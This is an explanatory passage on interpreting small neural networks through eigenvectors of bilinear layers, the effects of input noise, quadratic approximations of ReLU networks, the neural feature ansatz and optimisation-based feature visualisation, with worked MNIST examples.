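The eigenvectors are (1, 0) with eigenvalue 1 and (0, 1) with eigenvalue −1, so each eigenvector is a single pixel. Multiplying out the product confirms this, since (x1 + x2)(x1 − x2) = x1² − x2². The first pixel raises the class score and the second lowers it, which neither weight image shows.

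The expanded weights were blank for the pair of ReLU units that computed |x1 − x2|. A bilinear unit with w = v = (1, −1) computes (x1 − x2)² instead. Its matrix B is [1, −1; −1, 1], which has an eigenvector along (1, −1) with eigenvalue 2, so the contrast between x1 and x2 stays visible in the eigenvector.

The square changes how these images should be read. Reversing all the signs in an eigenvector changes nothing, so the choice of which regions are positive is arbitrary. An input gets a large value of (q · x)² if it matches the positive regions or the negative regions, but the two cancel if it matches both. Brightening pixel j slightly changes the score at the rate

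2 Σ_r λ_r (q_r · x) q_rj

so the effect of one pixel depends on the rest of the image, unlike in a linear classifier.

Eigenvectors can also be arbitrary when their eigenvalues are equal. Two units with w = v = (1, 0) and w = v = (0, 1) give the score x1² + x2². Two units with w = v = (1, 1) and w = v = (1, −1), each with an outgoing weight of ½, give the same score. B has the advantage of being the same for both pairs, while the weight images differ. But both eigenvalues of B are 1, so every direction is an eigenvector, and the software's choice among them has no meaning. If two eigenvalues are close but not equal, a small change in the weights can turn two clear images into mixtures of each other.

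### Digits and clothes

Pearce and colleagues applied this method to MNIST and to Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. Their network has a linear layer, with matrix E, before the bilinear one. They convert an eigenvector q back to pixels by computing Eᵀq and drawing the result. This conversion is exact because q · (Ex) = (Eᵀq) · x for any input image x.

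Most of the eigenvalues were close to zero. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier version of the work, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) used 300 hidden units and found that keeping ten eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by less than one per cent. This gives 100 images for all ten digits, compared with 600 for the two weight vectors of every hidden unit. The later paper reports a loss of 0.01 per cent with "a handful" of eigenvectors.

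On MNIST, the most important positive eigenvector of each digit resembled either the whole digit or a curve typical of it. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors responded to the top stroke at different positions, and the next two to the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors were harder to read, but they mostly responded to evidence against the digit, such as an upward curve at the top right. For the digit 4, the first negative eigenvector marked where extra ink would turn the 4 into a 9. On Fashion-MNIST, the top eigenvectors looked like edge detectors for features such as the gap between trouser legs or the neck and sleeves of a shirt.

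A clear eigenvector can still be misleading by itself. In the earlier paper, the three images that most strongly matched the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector for 1 responds to a horizontal line in the middle, so it probably cancels this mistake. Some eigenvectors also combined 1s at one slant, in the positive regions, with 1s at another slant, in the negative regions. Because eigenvectors have to be at right angles to each other, one useful feature may be split between several of them.

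Training the network again from different random weights produced similar images. The top eigenvectors from different runs had a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, and the similarity was generally higher for larger networks.

Pearce and colleagues also tried a task with a known answer, from a challenge that Casper set in 2023. A network had to label an MNIST image "true" if it resembled either one particular 1 or the negative of that 1, and "false" otherwise. They trained a bilinear network with biases on this rule, and the difference between its two outputs had one large positive eigenvalue. Its eigenvector showed the target digit. Because the network squares the match between the input and the eigenvector, this one image was enough to detect both the digit and its negative. This is stronger evidence than a resemblance to ordinary digits, because the researchers knew what the network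 should have learned, although the rule suits a squared match unusually well.

### Noise on the input

Without regularisation, the eigenvectors have large values at pixels near the edge of the image, where ink is rare. Pearce and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise to every training image removed most of these values and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. The noise didn't lower accuracy. In the earlier paper, which added noise at the input of every layer, validation accuracy rose from 98.05 to 98.34 per cent. Adding weight decay as well made the images even cleaner, but returned accuracy to its level without noise or weight decay.

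The formula for the score suggests why noise works at the edge. If every pixel receives independent Gaussian noise with variance σ², the score of image x varies with variance

4σ² ‖Bx‖² + 2σ⁴ Σ_jk B_jk²

The second term contains every squared entry of B, including those for pixels that never contain ink. Random variation in the scores tends to raise the cross-entropy loss, so training shrinks the entries that aren't useful. This is why noise, unlike dropout on the pixels, also shrinks weights at the border.

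To test whether the edge values made an unregularised network vulnerable, Pearce and colleagues built a pattern from the network's eigenvectors and restricted it to pixels that contain ink in fewer than one per cent of the images. Adding this pattern to test images lowered accuracy more than adding a scrambled version did, and the network more often predicted the digit that the pattern targeted.

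Other kinds of regularisation helped less. Switching random pixels to black or white lowered accuracy and clarity, and smooth patches of noise did worst. Dropout made almost no difference, even at rates above one half, although it had produced stroke-like weight images in the ReLU networks of Hinton and colleagues. Shifting the training digits by up to 7 pixels smoothed the eigenvectors, but overfitting still appeared as smooth patches.

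Pearce and colleagues are inconsistent about whether noise reduces the number of eigenvectors a reader has to examine. In their main text they associate more noise with fewer important eigenvalues, but in an appendix they measure the number and find that it rises with noise. Their measure is (Σ|λ_r|)² / Σ λ_r², which equals k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. By that measure, weight decay reduced the number of important eigenvectors while noise made each image sparser, so the appendix is probably more reliable.

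### The cost, and attempts to avoid it

Producing these images requires building or retraining the network with a bilinear layer. The eigenvectors then describe the new network, which may have learned something different from the old one. Pearce and colleagues had to train a bilinear network even for Casper's challenge, because their method doesn't apply to the network he supplied.

Retraining doesn't have to lower accuracy much on easy images. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) compares layers that apply different functions to one of the two weighted sums before multiplying the sums together. The table gives their accuracies after 20 passes through the data, averaged over five runs.

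| Function applied to one sum | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| none (bilinear) | 97.80% | 84.61% |
| ReLU | 97.70% | 84.22% |
| GELU, a smoothed ReLU | 97.89% | 86.81% |
| the new function | 97.85% | 86.16% |

All four are multiplying layers, so the table doesn't compare a bilinear network with an ordinary ReLU perceptron. On Fashion-MNIST, the bilinear layer scored about two points below GELU. The new function closed most of that gap, and its eigenvectors stayed close to those of a bilinear network, with cosine similarities of at least 0.95 for the most important ones. But the function is nonlinear, so the sum of squares no longer equals the score exactly.

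Depth is a bigger obstacle because, in a network with two bilinear layers, each eigenvector of the second layer has its own set of eigenvectors in the first. With 300 values per layer, there can be up to 90,000 images per digit. For MNIST, usually one positive and one negative eigenvalue stood out in the second layer, so Pearce and colleagues could focus on a few of these sets. They don't expect the full procedure to scale to large networks.

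Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, avoid retraining by approximating an existing ReLU network with a quadratic formula. One unit shows how this works. If its weighted sum z has a standard normal distribution, the best quadratic approximation is

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.2 + 0.5z + 0.2z²

The quadratic approximation captures about 97 per cent of the variance in a unit's output. Multiplying each unit's approximation by its outgoing weight and adding the results gives a class score with a linear part, which can be drawn as one image, and a quadratic part, which has eigenvectors. For Gaussian inputs, the linear part is the expanded weights with each unit's weights multiplied by the fraction of inputs on which that unit is active.

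On MNIST, the quadratic approximation explained over 95 per cent of the variance in the outputs of a network with one hidden layer. Belrose and Rigg drew the approximation's top eigenvector for the digit 3 at different points in a very long training run. The image was clearest between about 4,000 and 16,000 steps, after which the network began to overfit and artefacts appeared.

They also tested whether the approximation reflects how the original network works. They removed from every test image the ten directions, out of 784, that the linear part uses. People could still read the digits, but the ReLU network did no better than chance. Removing only the four most important directions was enough to bring its accuracy below 50 per cent.

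The approximation assumes that the inputs come from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, and Belrose and Rigg measured the 95 per cent on artificial samples from such a mixture. The exact calculation for the mixture was too large for their hardware, even for images this small, so they started from a simpler formula and improved it by training. The remaining 5 per cent of the variance could also matter a great deal for digits near a decision boundary.

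Work on bilinear layers has continued, mostly on data other than images. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) argues that ReLU networks mix their internal features together, so changing weights to suppress one behaviour risks damaging others. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) applies quadratic features to the internal values of language models and reports that the set of recovered input directions is stable even when the individual features vary, much as one would expect with tied eigenvalues. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, an August 2026 survey, lists bilinear layers as one of only three substantive lines of interpretability work in its field.

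### Adding up the weight vectors of a layer

For an ordinary network, there is also a matrix that needs neither retraining nor an approximation:

G = W1ᵀ W1 = Σ_u w_u w_uᵀ

Here w_u is the weight vector of hidden unit u. The entry of G for pixels j and k is the sum of w_uj w_uk over all hidden units. The diagonal entry for pixel j is the sum of the squared weights on that pixel, so the diagonal forms a single image for the whole layer. Each eigenvector of G also has the shape of the input.

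Reordering the units only changes the order of the sum, so G stays the same. It also stays the same under any rotation R of the hidden units, which mixes their weight vectors while preserving lengths and angles:

(R W1)ᵀ (R W1) = W1ᵀ Rᵀ R W1 = W1ᵀ W1

In the four-pixel bar detector, the two units had weights t + n and t − n, where t = (1, 1, 0, 0) is the bar and n = (3, −3, 3, −3) is the irregular part. Adding their contributions gives

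G = 2 t tᵀ + 2 n nᵀ

Since t and n are at right angles, they are eigenvectors of G, with eigenvalues 4 and 72. G therefore separates the bar from the irregular part, although neither weight image shows the bar. But the irregular part ranks first, because G is computed without the outgoing weights and so doesn't reflect that the two units cancel each other.

A weakness of G is that two networks that behave differently can share it. For example, rotating these two units can give them the weights √2 t and √2 n without changing G. If the outgoing weights rotate to match, a purely linear network computes the same scores as before, but a network with ReLUs doesn't. On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the ReLU network's score changes from 4 to 2.

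Conversely, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every score unchanged but multiplies the unit's contribution to G by 100. Even a unit with no outgoing weights, which can't affect the scores, contributes to G. The matrix can therefore show which pixels a network depends on only if training has kept the sizes of the weights in line with their usefulness.

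### The average gradient outer product

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, claim that training does roughly this. Their work, which appeared in *Science* in 2024, compares G with a matrix computed from the network's behaviour. For training image i, let g_i be the list of slopes that tells how fast the output changes with each pixel. The average gradient outer product is

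A = (1/N) Σ_i g_i g_iᵀ

The diagonal of A gives the average squared slope at each pixel. Rescaling a ReLU unit changes G but not A, because A depends only on what the network computes. The neural feature ansatz is the claim that in a trained network G is proportional to A or, in later versions of the claim, to a power of A.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested it on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, at 96 by 96 pixels. For four tasks, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the correlation between the entries of the two matrices was at least 0.97. In networks with five hidden layers, trained on 121 small non-image datasets, the median correlation was above 0.85. They started the first layer near zero and subtracted the starting weights before computing G, so the result is weaker evidence about a network that still contains a lot of starting noise.

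In some experiments, the diagonal of G formed a recognisable image. For a network trained to detect glasses, it showed the shape of a pair of glasses. When every training image joined a CIFAR-10 photograph to an MNIST digit, the diagonal was bright mainly in the half with the digit. In another experiment, each photograph had a small star in the corner, in one colour for trucks and another for planes, and the diagonal showed little besides the star.

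One network detected lipstick with 90.8 per cent accuracy, and its diagonal highlighted the eyes. When the researchers replaced the lips in every test photograph with those of one person, accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points. When they replaced the eyes instead, it fell by 27.2 points. They chose the eye region with the diagonal of A rather than G, but the test still confirms that the image highlighted pixels the network used.

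These images have no signs or class labels, because squaring removes the difference between evidence for and against a class. Like the weights themselves, they can also emphasize distractors. In the Gaussian example, the linear classifier with weights (1, 2) has diagonal entries of 1 and 4, so the pixel that only cancels noise, which an activation pattern would leave blank, looks four times as important as the pixel that differs between the classes.

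Later work shows that G is not always proportional to A. For a network with two linear layers, A equals W1ᵀ W2ᵀ W2 W1. If training keeps the layers balanced, meaning W2ᵀ W2 = W1 W1ᵀ, then A equals G², so G is the square root of A. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, extend this to L linear layers, where G equals A to the power 1/L. They also prove that weight decay gradually brings unbalanced layers to the same relation.

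With ReLUs, Tansley and colleagues give a counterexample:

f(x) = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2)

Each hidden unit takes input from one pixel, so G = [1, 0; 0, 1]. If all four combinations of input signs are equally common, each unit is active half the time and both are active a quarter of the time, which gives A = ¼ [2, 1; 1, 2]. No power of A is proportional to G. Adding a third unit with weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of zero changes G to [2, 1; 1, 2], which is proportional to A, even though the new unit doesn't affect the output. In the original network, the diagonals of G and A are already proportional, so images drawn from the diagonals would match even though the full matrices aren't proportional.

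*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) likewise notes that the similarity is typically high but imperfect, and that it depends on the starting weights, the architecture, the data and the training procedure. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) proposes a different relation for networks trained with weight decay. At convergence, the slopes of the loss and the penalty cancel, just as they did for a template. Multiplying that condition by W1ᵀ gives

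G = −(1 / (2λN)) Σ_i r_i x_iᵀ

where λ is the strength of the weight decay and r_i lists the slopes of the loss with respect to the pixels of image i. The right-hand side contains the training images themselves as well as the network's sensitivity to them. For someone who only wants to know which pixels affect the output, A is the safer matrix to draw, though it requires running the network on data.

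### Images found by optimisation

A programmer can also search for an image that makes a chosen unit's output as large as possible. The search starts from random noise, computes how the unit's output changes with each pixel, adjusts each pixel's value slightly in the direction that raises the output, and repeats these last two steps. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, credit the core idea to Erhan and colleagues (2009).

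For a first-layer unit, this only returns its weight image. The slope of the weighted sum w · x + b with respect to the pixels is w for every image, so each step adds a multiple of w. If the image's length is limited, the best input is w rescaled to that length, as for a class template. The bias doesn't change this, and neither does the ReLU, provided the best input activates the unit. In practice the search should use the weighted sum before the ReLU, because if the unit outputs zero for the starting image, the slope after the ReLU is zero too and the image never changes.

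Rules that favour smooth or realistic images do change the picture, but the new information comes from the rule. Suppose the search penalises unlikely images according to a Gaussian model of the training data, with covariance Σ_x and a mean of zero. It then maximises

w · x − ½ xᵀ Σ_x⁻¹ x

The solution is x = Σ_x w, which has the same shape as the unit's activation pattern. A blurring rule would also produce a smoother version of w, but no other information about the unit.

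For a class score in a bilinear network, the same search with a limit on the input's length finds the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, if that eigenvalue is positive. The starting noise determines the eigenvector's sign. The search doesn't find the other eigenvectors, including all those with negative eigenvalues.

Optimisation is more informative for units after the first hidden layer, because their weights have no pixel positions and the search takes the earlier ReLUs into account, which expanded weights do not. The resulting image can still be odd. In the bar detector, an input of length 1 in the shape of the bar scores 2.8. Inputs of the same length in the shapes of t + n and t − n switch off the second and first units respectively, and each scores 6.2. The search therefore returns one of these two irregular patterns, depending on the starting noise.

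*Feature Visualization* describes a similar problem in GoogLeNet, a large convolutional network. Without restrictions, the optimised images fill with fine-grained noise that strongly activates the unit but doesn't occur in photographs. The article attributes this partly to operations that skip or merge pixels. A perceptron doesn't have these operations, but the bar detector shows that ReLUs and cancelling weights can be enough to cause the problem.

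The usual remedies are to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, to shift or rotate the image slightly before each step, or to restrict the search to images that another trained model can generate. The last method gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell which parts come from the network and which from the other model. Penalising pixel differences can also remove real edges.

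A single optimised image shows only one way to activate a unit. *Feature Visualization* therefore optimises several images at once and rewards them for differing from each other. One unit that had seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads turned out to respond mainly to fur texture. Another responded to cats, foxes and cars.
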